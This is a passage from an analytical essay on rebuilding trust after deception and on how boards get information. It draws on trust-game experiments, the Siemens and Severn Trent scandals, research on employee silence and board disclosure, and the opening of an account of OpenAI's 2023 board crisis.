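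Some students instead got an open offer, "What will it take for you to cooperate again?" Of the 43 who received it, 26 asked for nothing, and these students cooperated in only 1.15 of the last five rounds. The researchers suspected that the question put the burden of repair on the victim, so they recruited 40 more students and asked them, "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" This group cooperated in 3.85 rounds, the most of any, and asked on average for less than they had lost. This comparison is weaker because the researchers added the group after the original experiment. Still, an executive facing an angry board would probably do better to offer to accept terms than to ask the directors what would satisfy them.

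The partner in this game exploited the students' cooperation but had not lied to them beforehand. Penance might repair less trust after a lie, and Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) provide some evidence for this in *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*. They ran four experiments on penance and "regulation", their term for a binding rule or outside check that limits the violator's future conduct. Both could repair trust, but only to the extent that people saw them as signs of repentance. The same was true of apologies, which they tested in the fourth experiment. In the second experiment, people found signs of repentance more informative after a competence violation than after an integrity violation.

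This suggests that a binding constraint restores the least trust in the person after deceit, when a board would most want one. If a constraint repairs trust by showing repentance, one that an executive asks for should restore more trust than one the board imposes, even though the same rule could protect the board equally well in both cases.

### Binding contracts and who gets the credit

Constraints have another drawback when people cooperate under them. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a 2002 experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan that used a slightly different trust game. The first player could keep $8 or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $24. The partner could then split the money evenly, $12 each, or keep $20 and return $4.

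All the participants who learned that their partner had chosen a binding contract passed the money. After two rounds, they learned that the partner had rejected the contract, and only about 40% passed. Among participants who played all four rounds without contracts, about 86% passed at the start, and their trust did not fall in the third round as it did in the other group.

Without a contract, passing pays more on average than keeping $8 only if the chance of an even split is above one half. Two rounds of fair treatment under the contract evidently had not convinced most participants that an even split was that likely. Malhotra and Murnighan argue that people credited the contract for the partner's good conduct and so learned little about the partner. This result is direct evidence for the earlier point that strong controls can keep trust from growing.

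However, the size of the fall may overstate the effect. A partner who accepts a contract and then rejects it looks like someone planning to cheat, so participants had good reason to be wary even if they had learned something from the earlier rounds. In a cleaner test, the experimenter would take the contract away from partners who wanted to keep it.

Other research is more favourable to contracts. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* covers a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger that challenges the idea that formal contracts crowd out trust between companies. In *Norms and Contracting*, Kessler and Leider (2012) had people in a laboratory make simple agreements before playing one of four games. The most effective agreement always included an unenforceable "handshake" to do what was best for both players. Malhotra and Murnighan also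 favoured nonbinding agreements, because someone who keeps one gets the credit for it.

Robbins (2016) describes research in which constraints raise trust in the short run and undermine it later. He argues that the effect depends on how people explain good conduct, and is strongly positive when they attribute it to the situation. On that view, a contract can make people more willing to rely on a partner even though they learn little about the partner's character.

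### Trust in a person and safety without it

A board that wants to work with an executive again after a breach can either try to restore its trust in the executive or reduce its need for trust. When apologies, promises and penance work in the first trust game, they do so by raising *q*, the participant's estimate of the chance that the partner will return $9.

A binding constraint can change what happens if the partner cheats without changing *q*. Suppose a rule guaranteed the participant $4.50 whenever the partner tried to keep everything. Passing would then be worth 9*q* + 4.5(1 − *q*), which is more than $6 when *q* is above one-third, compared with two-thirds without the rule. If the rule guaranteed $6, the participant could pass without risking a loss, even if they were certain the partner would cheat.

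Participants pass more often in both cases, so an observer who saw only their choices could not tell which had changed. The difference appears when the constraint or incentive is removed, as it was when the partner rejected the contract and in the last round of Lount's game.

Suppose an executive misleads a board about a safety test, and the directors then require the testers to send every report straight to the board. The directors could then sensibly work with an executive they still distrusted. But they would be wrong to take a year of accurate reports as proof of the executive's honesty and drop the rule, because reports that bypass the executive don't test that honesty.

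After deceit, it is safer to put the constraint in place first and let trust recover later, if it does. Promises did little in the round after the lies, and signs of repentance are less informative after an integrity violation. A rule can protect the board from the first day, but it covers only the problems its drafters foresaw and can check. The board also depends on executives to report problems nobody foresaw. To learn whether an executive does that, directors need to leave some matters to the executive's discretion and later find out from someone else what the executive didn't tell them.

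### What small stakes and anonymous partners leave out

The sums in these games were tiny. Schweitzer and colleagues paid participants for one round chosen at random, so a participant could lose at most $6. In Bottom's game, the small penance cost the partner about 36 cents and the large one about 72. The two worked equally well, but we can infer very little from that about whether a chief executive who misled a board should give up a bonus or a seat on the board. Bottom and colleagues pointed out that more serious breaches would be hard to stage ethically.

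The partners were also anonymous, and no participant had to worry that a partner would retaliate outside the game. Participants could stop trusting a partner at the cost of a few dollars, whereas a board that stops relying on its chief executive has to find a replacement or work around the current one. A safety researcher who distrusts an executive may depend on that executive for pay, computing power and a reference.

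The experiments also don't settle how a long relationship affects reactions to a breach. Lount and colleagues found that earlier cooperation softened the effect of a breach, but they warned that ten rounds are not equivalent to months or years of working with a colleague, and that real reactions may be stronger. In Bottom's experiment, 40% of students in the longer games sent their partner disparaging messages, compared with about 25% in the shorter ones. Schweitzer and colleagues cited a theory that breaches do more harm in established relationships.

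The games also made every breach easy to detect. After each round, participants saw what the partner had done, and from round 3 Schweitzer's participants could compare the promise with the $9. Those who didn't pass money still learned what the partner would have returned, which the researchers acknowledged made recovery easier. Directors don't get this feedback, so they may never find out that an executive left something out, or that an executive they stopped relying on has since become honest.

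## Two companies that tried to repair trust after deception: Siemens and a British utility

Unlike the partners in the trust games, companies can deceive people for years before anyone finds out, and repairing the damage takes years more. Researchers have studied this process at Siemens, a German engineering group that paid bribes around the world, and at Severn Trent Water, a British utility that gave its regulator false data.

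### What Siemens changed

Munich prosecutors raided Siemens' offices and its managers' homes in November 2006. The US Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum* sets out what investigators found. Between March 2001 and 2007, Siemens paid out about $1.36 billion through slush funds, sham consultants and similar channels, and it intended $805.5 million of this, in whole or in part, as bribes for foreign officials. Some managers signed payment approvals on Post-it notes to hide who had authorised the payments. The legal, compliance and internal audit departments, which should have stopped the bribery, played a significant part in it.

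Siemens had not reported any of this before the raids. Afterwards it replaced nearly all its top leaders, including the chairman, the chief executive, the general counsel and the heads of audit and compliance. The outgoing chairman and chief executive denied knowing about the bribes. The new chief executive, Peter Löscher, came from the drug company Merck and replaced between 40% and 80% of executives at each of the top three levels, according to a summary of his account in *Siemens and the battle against bribery and corruption*.

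Siemens also hired a law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, to investigate. The lawyers and their accountants billed more than 1.5 million hours and held over 1,750 interviews in 34 countries. Despite nearly a year of pressure to cooperate, many employees kept quiet or gave false accounts until October 2007, when Siemens promised not to dismiss or sue anyone below the most senior ranks who told investigators the whole truth. This amnesty and a later leniency programme led more than 100 people to provide information they had withheld.

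*Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations* (Eberl, Geiger and Aßländer, 2015) lists 43 measures that Siemens took between November 2006 and January 2012. Thirteen changed the rules, nine added monitoring and six replaced people, while only three aimed directly at the company's culture. Siemens banned consultancy contracts in sales, opened a hotline for whistleblowers and issued ten pages of guidance on gifts and invitations. As part of its US plea agreement, it also accepted an outside monitor for four years, a binding constraint of the kind tested in the laboratory.

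### Why outsiders liked the new rules better than staff did

To find out how people reacted, Eberl and colleagues searched German, British and American newspapers from 2004 to 2012 and selected 458 articles about the scandal. They sorted the statements in them by speaker and attitude, then checked the employees' side against a union newsletter and a few interviews.

| Subject of the statement | Outsiders, positive | Outsiders, negative | Insiders, positive | Insiders, negative |
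| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in Siemens | 17 | 81 | 3 | 36 |
| Siemens' integrity | 3 | 41 | 6 | 8 |
| The rule changes | 24 | 4 | 10 | 36 |

Outsiders, such as shareholders and anti-corruption groups, mostly approved of the rules. They began making positive statements in May 2008 and stopped expressing distrust at the end of that year. Employees also stopped expressing distrust in 2008, but hardly any expressed trust afterwards, and they kept complaining about the rules until 2012. Top managers made most of the positive statements that came from insiders.

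Eberl and colleagues attribute this to staff having to apply rules that outsiders only read. Rule writers cannot foresee every situation, so employees need judgement and may sometimes have to break a rule's wording to serve its purpose. A second rule about when to break the first would have the same problem. The researchers conclude that staff need shared informal norms to tell a sensible exception from a real violation, and that Siemens had tightened its rules before such norms could develop.

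The works council, which represents employees, called the gift guidance "totally impracticable" and considered legal action. Employees who worked for several departments could attend only one of the company's Christmas parties. The staff help desk mostly got questions about restaurant invitations, lifts home and gifts. By March 2008, Löscher was conceding that the company had overcorrected.

Some staff probably took the rules as a sign of distrust. One Siemens veteran told the researchers that integrity had never been an issue for ordinary employees, and people who feel innocent may well resent having to justify a taxi ride. But most of the quoted employees said that the rules were unworkable or that they were afraid of breaking them, which is different from feeling distrusted. The lack of later praise from staff is also weak evidence that they felt distrusted, since newspapers seldom report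 that employees are content.

Fear affects oversight whether or not staff felt distrusted. Another employee recalled that when the outside lawyers arrived, "everybody was afraid to say something wrong". An AI company that responded to a scandal by restricting who could discuss test results might reassure investors but make its researchers similarly guarded.

The claim that tighter rules won back outsiders' trust is also less well supported than it looks. Siemens did most of its tightening in 2006 and 2007, when outsiders' trust was at its lowest. From July 2008, every listed rule change simplified the rules, relaxed them or adapted them to particular countries, so outsiders' trust recovered largely while Siemens was loosening its rules. The earlier tightening may have worked with a delay, but the recovery could also have come from Siemens' new leaders and its December 2008 settlement, in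 which American prosecutors praised its reforms. At least one of the 17 positive statements credited to outsiders came from Siemens' own chairman, who said that the American authorities trusted the company.

### Severn Trent Water's two boards

Severn Trent Water serves about four million homes and businesses, which cannot switch to another supplier. The regulator, Ofwat, sets the company's prices and performance targets using data the company supplies. Ofwat lacked the resources to audit the data itself, so it depended on Severn Trent to report accurately, much as a board depends on its executives.

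*Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* (Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, 2014) describes how the British utility misreported its performance between 2000 and 2005. In 2002, an employee warned his boss that meeting the targets on paper would require being "economical with the truth". The boss signed off the false figures anyway. In spring 2004, another employee used the company's whistleblowing procedure to report an instruction to manipulate data on leaks and bad debts.

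The board told Ofwat about the allegation but publicly denied it. It gave the inquiry to the auditors who had just approved the company's accounts, supervised by a senior finance manager. Senior managers repeatedly reworked the auditors' report, and the board sent Ofwat only an edited summary that left out key evidence. The company also began disciplinary proceedings against the whistleblower, who took his story to a newspaper in November 2004.

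Most of the board left in early 2005, officially for unrelated reasons. When the new board learned in February 2006 that the customer relations department had also been falsifying data, it told Ofwat at once and promised to share everything it found. An internal team interviewed 30 people over six months, and outside assessors checked its work. The team discovered that the department kept a fraudulent set of procedure manuals and planned to swap it for the official set whenever inspectors came. Severn Trent gave Ofwat the documents immediately.

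In March 2006, while the investigation was still under way, Ofwat ordered Severn Trent to cut bills by £42 million over the earlier false figures. The company disputed the amount privately but accepted it, apologised "unreservedly" and volunteered another £10.6 million in refunds. In 2008 it accepted a £35.8 million fine from Ofwat, then pleaded guilty in a criminal court, where the judge halved the fine to £2 million because of the early plea and the company's cooperation.

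The company gave managers clearer responsibilities and tighter financial controls, and tied each director's performance to 20 published measures. It revised its whistleblowing policy and trained staff in ethics. The chief executive also toured the company's sites in 2006, telling employees in groups of about 50 that the company was guilty. When they blamed the customer relations team, he asked whether any of them could look him in the eye and say they always followed procedure exactly, and none could.

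The contrast between the two boards is a little less sharp than this sequence suggests. The old board started the proceedings against the whistleblower, but the new one evidently did not stop them. The paper's timeline dates his hearing for gross misconduct to 3 March 2006, a year after the new board took over and four days before the company's public apology. Severn Trent compensated him in November 2007.

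### How each group responded to the utility

The regulator, Ofwat, responded most clearly. It let Severn Trent investigate the customer data itself, even though the company's previous internal inquiry had misled Ofwat. But Ofwat kept its power to punish the company, and used it two years later.

**Customers** made 20,895 written complaints in 2009–10, down from 68,874 in 2006–07, and the official consumer body went from criticising the company to praising it. These changes reflect better service, but they are weak evidence of whether customers believed what the company told them.

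Shareholders hardly reacted to the scandal. The share price fell significantly only once, after Ofwat's interim findings, and recovered within seven days. The final dividend rose from 28.6p in 2003–04 to 72.3p in 2009–10.

The union official the researchers interviewed welcomed the new openness, but some employees were angry with the whistleblower and many wanted the board to defend the company. The company's own measure of employee motivation rose from 76% in 2006–07 to 83% in 2008–09, then fell to 74%.

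Gillespie and colleagues had no direct measure of trust for any of these groups, so they inferred trustworthiness from performance figures, promises kept and public statements. Performance figures are risky evidence because a dishonest company can score as well as a reformed one. Severn Trent scored 38 out of 38 for customer service in 2004–05, when the data were misleading, only 4 in each of the next two years, and 38 again in 2008–09, after it had reformed.

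### Time, money and people

| | Siemens | Severn Trent Water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the deception | Mid-1990s to 2007 | 2000 to 2005 |
| What made it public | Police raids, November 2006 | A whistleblower's newspaper interview, November 2004 |
| New leadership | Chairman and chief executive named within about six months | Most of the board replaced within about four months |
| From exposure to final major penalty | About two years | About three and a half years |
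| Fines and repayments | More than $1.6 billion | £38 million in fines and costs, £42 million in bill cuts, £10.6 million in voluntary refunds |
| Some costs of reform | More than $150 million for one outside firm's help | £13.9 million for better processes and training, £45 million for leak control |

The Siemens penalty figures come from the Department of Justice's *Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty to Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2008) and include payments to German authorities. Siemens settled sooner than the British utility despite a much larger scandal, perhaps because it could afford such a large investigation.

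Cooperation also saved both companies money. American sentencing guidelines suggested a criminal fine of $1.35 billion to $2.70 billion for Siemens, but prosecutors asked for $448.5 million, citing its cooperation, its reforms and what it was paying elsewhere. With so much money at stake, Siemens's candour at that stage was not strong evidence that its character had changed. Severn Trent's voluntary refunds are somewhat better evidence, although its managers also hoped the refunds would improve the company's image.

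### Whether the reforms caused the recovery

Eberl and colleagues chose Siemens partly because people in its industry regarded it as a model of how to deal with bribery. Gillespie and colleagues chose Severn Trent partly because its senior managers would give interviews and share internal documents, which managers are probably more willing to do after a success. Five of their six interviewees were senior managers. Both companies had already appeared in Dietz and Gillespie's report *The Recovery of Trust*, as Kahaner (2012) describes. Eberl and colleagues used that report to check their account of outsiders' views, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

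Each company also changed its leaders, rules, culture and dealings with the authorities at roughly the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered. We don't know whether equally thorough reforms failed elsewhere. Severn Trent's monopoly helped it survive, because its customers could not leave.

The comparison between Severn Trent's two boards is the best causal evidence in either study, since the company, the regulator and much of the workforce stayed the same. The whistleblower went to the press after the old board concealed evidence, but Ofwat let the company investigate itself once the new board had disclosed evidence. However, the new directors were not defending their own conduct, and a newspaper had already exposed the company by the time they took over.

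Gillespie and colleagues see the case as challenging experiments in which denial worked better than apology after deceit. But the applicant in those experiments apologised for her own dishonesty, whereas Severn Trent's new managers apologised for other people's and repeatedly pointed out that the culprits had left. The old board's denial failed after contrary evidence emerged, and applicants in the experiments who were caught in a false denial also did badly on hiring.

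Both companies regained some trust after removing the people who were in charge during the deception. The main limitation for a board deciding whether to keep a chief executive is that neither case tests whether an executive who has deceived an overseer can regain that overseer's trust while staying in the job. Gillespie and colleagues propose that replacing top managers helps repair trust, but they call for comparisons with companies that kept theirs.

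Such comparisons would need to include failures. Dietz also co-wrote a study of four organisations disrupted by the financial crisis, comparing those that preserved employees' trust with those that did not. Its design is stronger, but it concerns keeping trust rather than repairing it after deceit. Better measurement would also help. *Employee trust-repair practices* (Kähkönen, Vanhala and Blomqvist, 2023) presents a 14-item questionnaire on how employees see their employer's efforts to repair trust, tested on staff at a non-profit and in the Finnish Army's administration. Neither company study included a systematic survey of staff on such questions.

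Severn Trent's later record is mixed. Within a year of the company being named Utility of the Year in December 2009, inspectors found fabricated results at a laboratory in a sister business, so the reforms had not reached the whole group. In 2024, a court fined the water company about £2 million for letting raw sewage into the River Trent. The Environment Agency's *Severn Trent Water fined £2 million for ‘reckless’ pollution* (2024) describes the cause as a reckless failure of contingency planning; the case did not involve deception. In July 2026, Ofwat found that the company had also breached its wastewater duties, but imposed no fine. Morningstar's *Severn Trent escapes fine in UK wastewater probe as reduces spills* reports that this was partly because Severn Trent had identified the problems itself before Ofwat opened its case.

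## Studies of what overseers are told: upward reporting and friendly boards

At both Siemens and Severn Trent, employees knew about the deception well before any prosecutor or regulator did. Management researchers have studied how often employees keep bad news from their superiors, and whether trust makes employees more forthcoming. Economists have studied similar questions about chief executives and their boards.

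### Trust and accurate reports

In a 1972 experiment, Zand gave groups of business executives identical facts about a difficult manufacturing and marketing problem. He briefed half the groups to expect trusting behaviour and half to expect untrusting behaviour. The high-trust groups did significantly better at clarifying goals, exchanging realistic information, searching widely for solutions and committing to carry them out. R. Wayne Boss later ran a similar experiment and also found that high-trust groups solved problems better.

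Zand set the level of trust himself, so his experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey would be. But executives who expected distrust may only have been playing a role, and a briefing is a poor substitute for years of experience with a particular boss.

Studies of how subordinates report to superiors reached similar conclusions. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, cite several studies, including Roberts and O'Reilly (1974), in which subordinates played down negative information. Researchers suspected that the causes were distrust of the superior, the superior's influence, and the subordinate's ambition. The review *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* lists several studies, including one by O'Reilly and Roberts, that linked trust in a superior to more open and accurate reports. The evidence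 on ambition is mixed. O'Reilly (1978) found signs that people who cared little about promotion deliberately distorted information less, but the statistical support was so weak that he concluded ambition hardly mattered.

These findings are correlations, and people may come to trust a boss because their earlier candour went well. They also concern subordinates' trust in their superiors, not the reverse, so a board that wants accurate reports has to ask whether its executives trust it.

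Managers may not notice when reports are distorted. In *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, Tourish surveyed 146 staff at a health care organisation, interviewed 15 of them in detail and held six focus groups of six people each. Staff seldom gave informal feedback to those above them, and the feedback they gave was inaccurately positive. Senior managers overestimated how much feedback they received, discouraged criticism and would not consider that their picture might be distorted. If AI executives are similar, they could tell a board in good faith, but wrongly, that staff raise concerns freely.

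### Why employees keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes, who worked in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The 85% figure includes anyone who had ever kept quiet, so it doesn't measure the share of problems that went unreported.

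Interviewees most often kept quiet about a colleague's or boss's competence (37.5%) and about problems with how the organisation worked (35%). A fifth said they had kept quiet about ethical or fairness issues. One man at a non-profit said that when there were holes in the research process, "we generally don't say anything" to the project directors.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 interviewees |
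| --- | --- |
| Their own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear that others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| A belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |
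| An unsupportive or distant supervisor | 20% |

A policy against retaliation would have addressed a reason for keeping quiet that only nine of the 40 interviewees gave. Twelve mentioned being labeled, but the sample is too small for the ranking to mean much. Still, a company could clearly ban retaliation and leave its employees with plenty of other reasons to keep quiet.

Milliken and colleagues offered a theory, which they called speculative, of why people worry so much about being labeled troublemakers. Colleagues trust a person with that label less and leave them out of discussions. The person then finds it harder to get cooperation, does the job less well and misses promotions. If the theory is right, a safety researcher who complains about a launch could suffer serious harm without any executive deciding to punish them, and an investigation looking for such a decision would find none.

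Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. It is therefore risky to assume that someone will report a problem because many people know about it. Suppose five researchers know of a flaw in a test and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 3%. If they follow one another, so that either all of them report it or none do, the chance is 50%.

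The interviewees were fairly young and inexperienced, and they described events from memory. Milliken and colleagues thought MBA students would like to see themselves as people who speak up, in which case the study undercounts silence. But the researchers had told the classes what the study was about, and students with a grievance may have been keener to volunteer.

### Why the best hospital units reported the most errors

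An overseer who cannot hear every conversation may rely on the number of reported problems, but that number can be misleading. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected drug errors where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

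Edmondson then had a second researcher, who did not know her results or hypotheses, observe the units and interview staff. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses described mistakes as "natural and normal to document" and said they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager. Other units were punitive. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse who had made a mistake and "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences.

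In a hypothetical example, an open unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while a punitive unit makes 40 and reports 20%. The open unit reports 16 errors and the punitive unit reports eight, so the punitive unit looks safer when judged by reports, even though it makes twice as many errors.

Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson arrived at her explanation after seeing the result. The second researcher's observations support the claim that staff in some units were more willing to report errors, but they don't show that those units made fewer of them.

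Later research gives the explanation some support. The review *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* summarises a study by Vogus and Sutcliffe of 78 nursing units in ten hospitals. Units that trusted their manager more reported more errors where safety practices were weak, but trust made no difference where practices were strong. One would expect this pattern if weak practices produce more errors and trust affects how many of them staff report. In *Psychological Safety as a Mediator of the Relationship Between Inclusive Leadership*, Lee and Dahinten (2021) surveyed 526 nurses in South Korea and linked inclusive managers to more speaking up and more error reporting, partly through psychological safety, the sense that people can speak up without humiliation or punishment. But they measured error reporting by what nurses said they intended to do.

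Whether psychological safety makes patients safer is less certain. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a 2025 review, found a significant relationship between the two in only five of nine studies. It also notes that a low reporting rate can mean either good performance or fear.

An AI company's board has the same difficulty if it hears of only two safety concerns in a year. It could learn more by having an outsider look for problems and then checking how many of them staff had already reported. If the outsider found ten serious problems and staff had reported three of them, the board could estimate that it hears of about 30% of serious problems unprompted. The board can't get this estimate from a count of complaints, though it would be rough, especially if outsiders and staff tend to notice the same obvious problems.

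### When a stricter board learns less

Chief executives also decide how much to tell their boards. *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (Adams, 2009) summarises a model of this decision that the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira published in 2007. In the model, a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. When the chief executive shares private information, the board gives better advice, but the same information helps it monitor more intensively, and the chief executive loses some control. If the board is very independent, the expected loss of control can outweigh the benefit of better advice, and the chief executive shares less.

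In a simplified example with invented numbers, an executive knows about a worrying test result that the board can't discover by itself. If the executive shares it, the board gives advice worth *A* = 10 to the executive. With probability *m*, the board also overrules the executive's launch plan, and the executive loses *L* = 25. The executive gains by telling the board if *A* is greater than *mL*, which here means *m* must be below 0.4.

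| Board | Chance it overrules if informed | Executive's expected gain from telling it | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very friendly | 0.1 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | Learns of the result, overrules 10% of the time |
| Fairly friendly | 0.3 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | Learns of the result, overrules 30% of the time |
| Strict | 0.6 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Never learns of the result, never overrules |

The strict board has the least control over the launch, and the strictest board the executive will still confide in, with *m* just under 0.4, has the most.

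A strict board can't easily solve this by promising to be lenient, because the executive can foresee that the board will have good reason to act on the result once it knows about it. The promise is more believable from directors who are friendly with the executive, so in the model shareholders can sometimes do better with a less independent board. Adams also cites the economist Bengt Holmstrom, who argued that a board needs executives' trust to get information and that too much intervention destroys that trust.

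The argument is weaker for safety oversight. Adams and Ferreira asked what was best for shareholders, who may accept a few bad decisions in return for better advice on the rest. A board trying to prevent a catastrophe may not be able to accept even a few. A safety committee may also have little advice that executives want. If *A* were 2 instead of 10, the executive would confide only in a board that overruled less than 8% of the time. A committee that can halt a launch but has little useful advice to offer should therefore expect executives to volunteer very little information.

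### What directors say about their own boards

To test these ideas, Adams surveyed the directors and chief executives of every publicly traded company in Sweden. About 37% of the directors and 30% of the chief executives responded, giving her 628 replies, 502 of them from directors. Directors rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice were more likely to say that management gave them enough information. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors participated less in board discussions. Among directors who worked in the company's industry, and so should have found the information easiest to understand, the monitors felt less informed. Directors who were friends with the chief executive saw their role as more advisory.

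These findings fit the model, but directors cannot report information that was kept from them. On average, directors agreed fairly strongly that they received enough information (4.8 out of 6), but those whose chief executive was hiding something might well have given the same answer. A chief executive might also flatter directors by asking for advice, which would make them feel informed whether or not they were.

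Adams describes a 2008 study by Schmidt that avoids this problem by measuring takeover returns instead of opinions. Among companies with a particular need for advice, returns were higher when directors had social ties to the chief executive. This supports the claim that friendly boards can help with business decisions, but it provides little evidence about whether they would stop a dangerous product.

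### Trust that replaces checking

Friendliness may also reduce the board's own checks. In a 2004 study of self-managing teams, Claus Langfred found that members who trusted one another more monitored one another less. This hurt performance when members had a lot of individual autonomy, because they missed problems in one another's work.

The difference in tasks may explain why Langfred's result seems to contradict Zand's. Zand's executives worked on one problem from the same facts, so they lost little by not checking on each other. When team members work separately, each sees only part of what the others do. A board and its executives are more like Langfred's teams, because executives do nearly all their work out of the directors' sight. The comparison is loose, since directors are not the chief executive's teammates, but it suggests that a trusting board should worry most about what it has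 delegated.

A chief executive who confides in a friendly board also chooses what to confide. The directors may learn about many problems but miss the few that would have changed their opinion of the executive. In the earlier calculation, a board that checked less as relations improved could learn of fewer serious problems. The Adams and Ferreira model shows how checking more could have the same result. A board can't tell from how well it gets on with its executives whether checking too little or too much is the greater danger.

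### Doubts that directors keep to themselves

A board may not act on the information it receives. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors (those who do not work for the company) at more than 200 medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, these directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy, a bias known as pluralistic ignorance. They were then less likely to voice those concerns, and the board was less likely to change course.

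Stanford Social Innovation Review illustrates the bias with a small public health group in Denver. Its board spent months discussing an illegal needle exchange that one forceful member had proposed. The vice president, Mary Seawell, thought she was the only one with doubts. When she finally objected, several others quickly agreed.

In the group experiments, the researchers told each group to discuss the job applicant, but on a real board somebody has to raise a subject first. Malenko, who models how boards make decisions, notes that even fully independent directors may be reluctant to disagree with the prevailing view.

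Unspoken doubts were most common on boards whose directors differed in gender, education and professional background and had few friendships with one another. This was surprising because researchers had often blamed silence on groups being too close. It also complicates the idea of a friendly board, since friendship among outside directors may help them share doubts about the chief executive, while friendship with the chief executive may reduce those doubts. Researchers had not worked out when social ties encourage dissent and when they suppress it.

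Westphal suggested appointing a devil's advocate, or asking directors to write down the pros and cons of a strategy anonymously for the chair to read out. Before a launch vote, a safety committee could use the same anonymous method to ask its members what would make them delay the model. Directors would then learn how many colleagues had doubts before anyone had to defend one openly.

### What a disclosure rule should change

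In the Adams and Ferreira model, chief executives may withhold private information. A rule that requires disclosure, such as the reporting duties some AI developers now have, adds a penalty for withholding it. Let *c* be the chance that the board discovers the withheld information, and *P* the penalty. The executive now gains by telling the board if *A* + *cP* is greater than *mL*.

With the strict board from the illustration, *cP* has to be more than 5. A penalty of 50 works if the board has more than a 10% chance of finding out, while a penalty of 20 requires a chance above 25%. A board could then be both strict and well informed, which is difficult in the original model. But if the chance of finding out were only 5%, a penalty of 50 would not be enough, and the executive would keep quiet as before.

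That chance depends largely on staff, because they are often the only other people who know. A disclosure rule for executives is therefore likely to work better if researchers can also reach the board without going through them. Milliken and colleagues recommended channels outside the normal hierarchy, such as an ombudsman, with confidentiality for people who raise sensitive issues. Requiring researchers to report certain results might help even more. Colleagues have less reason to call someone a troublemaker for sending a required report, and a researcher who must send it doesn't have to guess whether anyone else will.

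If Edmondson was right, reports of problems should increase after such a rule takes effect, most where people had been afraid to report. A board that treated the increase as proof of worsening safety and blamed the managers whose teams reported most would teach those managers to discourage reports.

Many of the concerns that Milliken's interviewees kept to themselves, such as a colleague's incompetence or a badly designed process, would be hard to specify in a disclosure rule. A researcher's feeling that a test is measuring the wrong thing is similarly hard to specify, so a rule is unlikely to get the researcher to report it.

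A disclosure rule could also discourage executives from commissioning tests, because an executive who must report every bad result can avoid having one to report by not running the test. To prevent that, the rule would have to specify which tests the company must run as well as which results it must share.

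## OpenAI's board and Sam Altman, 2022 to 2026

Until OpenAI restructured in 2025, its nonprofit board oversaw the for-profit company that built the models, and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever all worked at the company. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman. He returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

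Much of the detailed evidence about why the board fired Altman comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, alleging that they had turned a charity into a moneymaking business. Most of the main participants testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, in person or on video. None of them was neutral. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to see Altman as a liar, and Altman was defending his reputation. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision after which they lost their seats. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, now run their own AI companies.

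### What the board was not told

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board beforehand. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to courtroom notes in The Verge (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a slightly different account, in which she first heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Toner was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She came to believe that Altman did not want to help the board do its job.

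Shivon Zilis, also a director then, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company. Zilis works for Musk's Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence against Altman would be weak by itself, but on this point it matches Toner's. She had texted Altman in sympathy after his dismissal, which doesn't suggest she held a grudge at the time.

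It is less clear why Altman did not tell the board about the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI described it as a research preview, and its executives may not have expected the release to matter much. If so, Altman misjudged what a board would want to know, which is a competence violation. Toner thought he preferred an uninformed board, which would make the omission an integrity violation. Even if the first explanation is right, he fell short on candour, because an overseer needs to be told about a product launch without having to ask.

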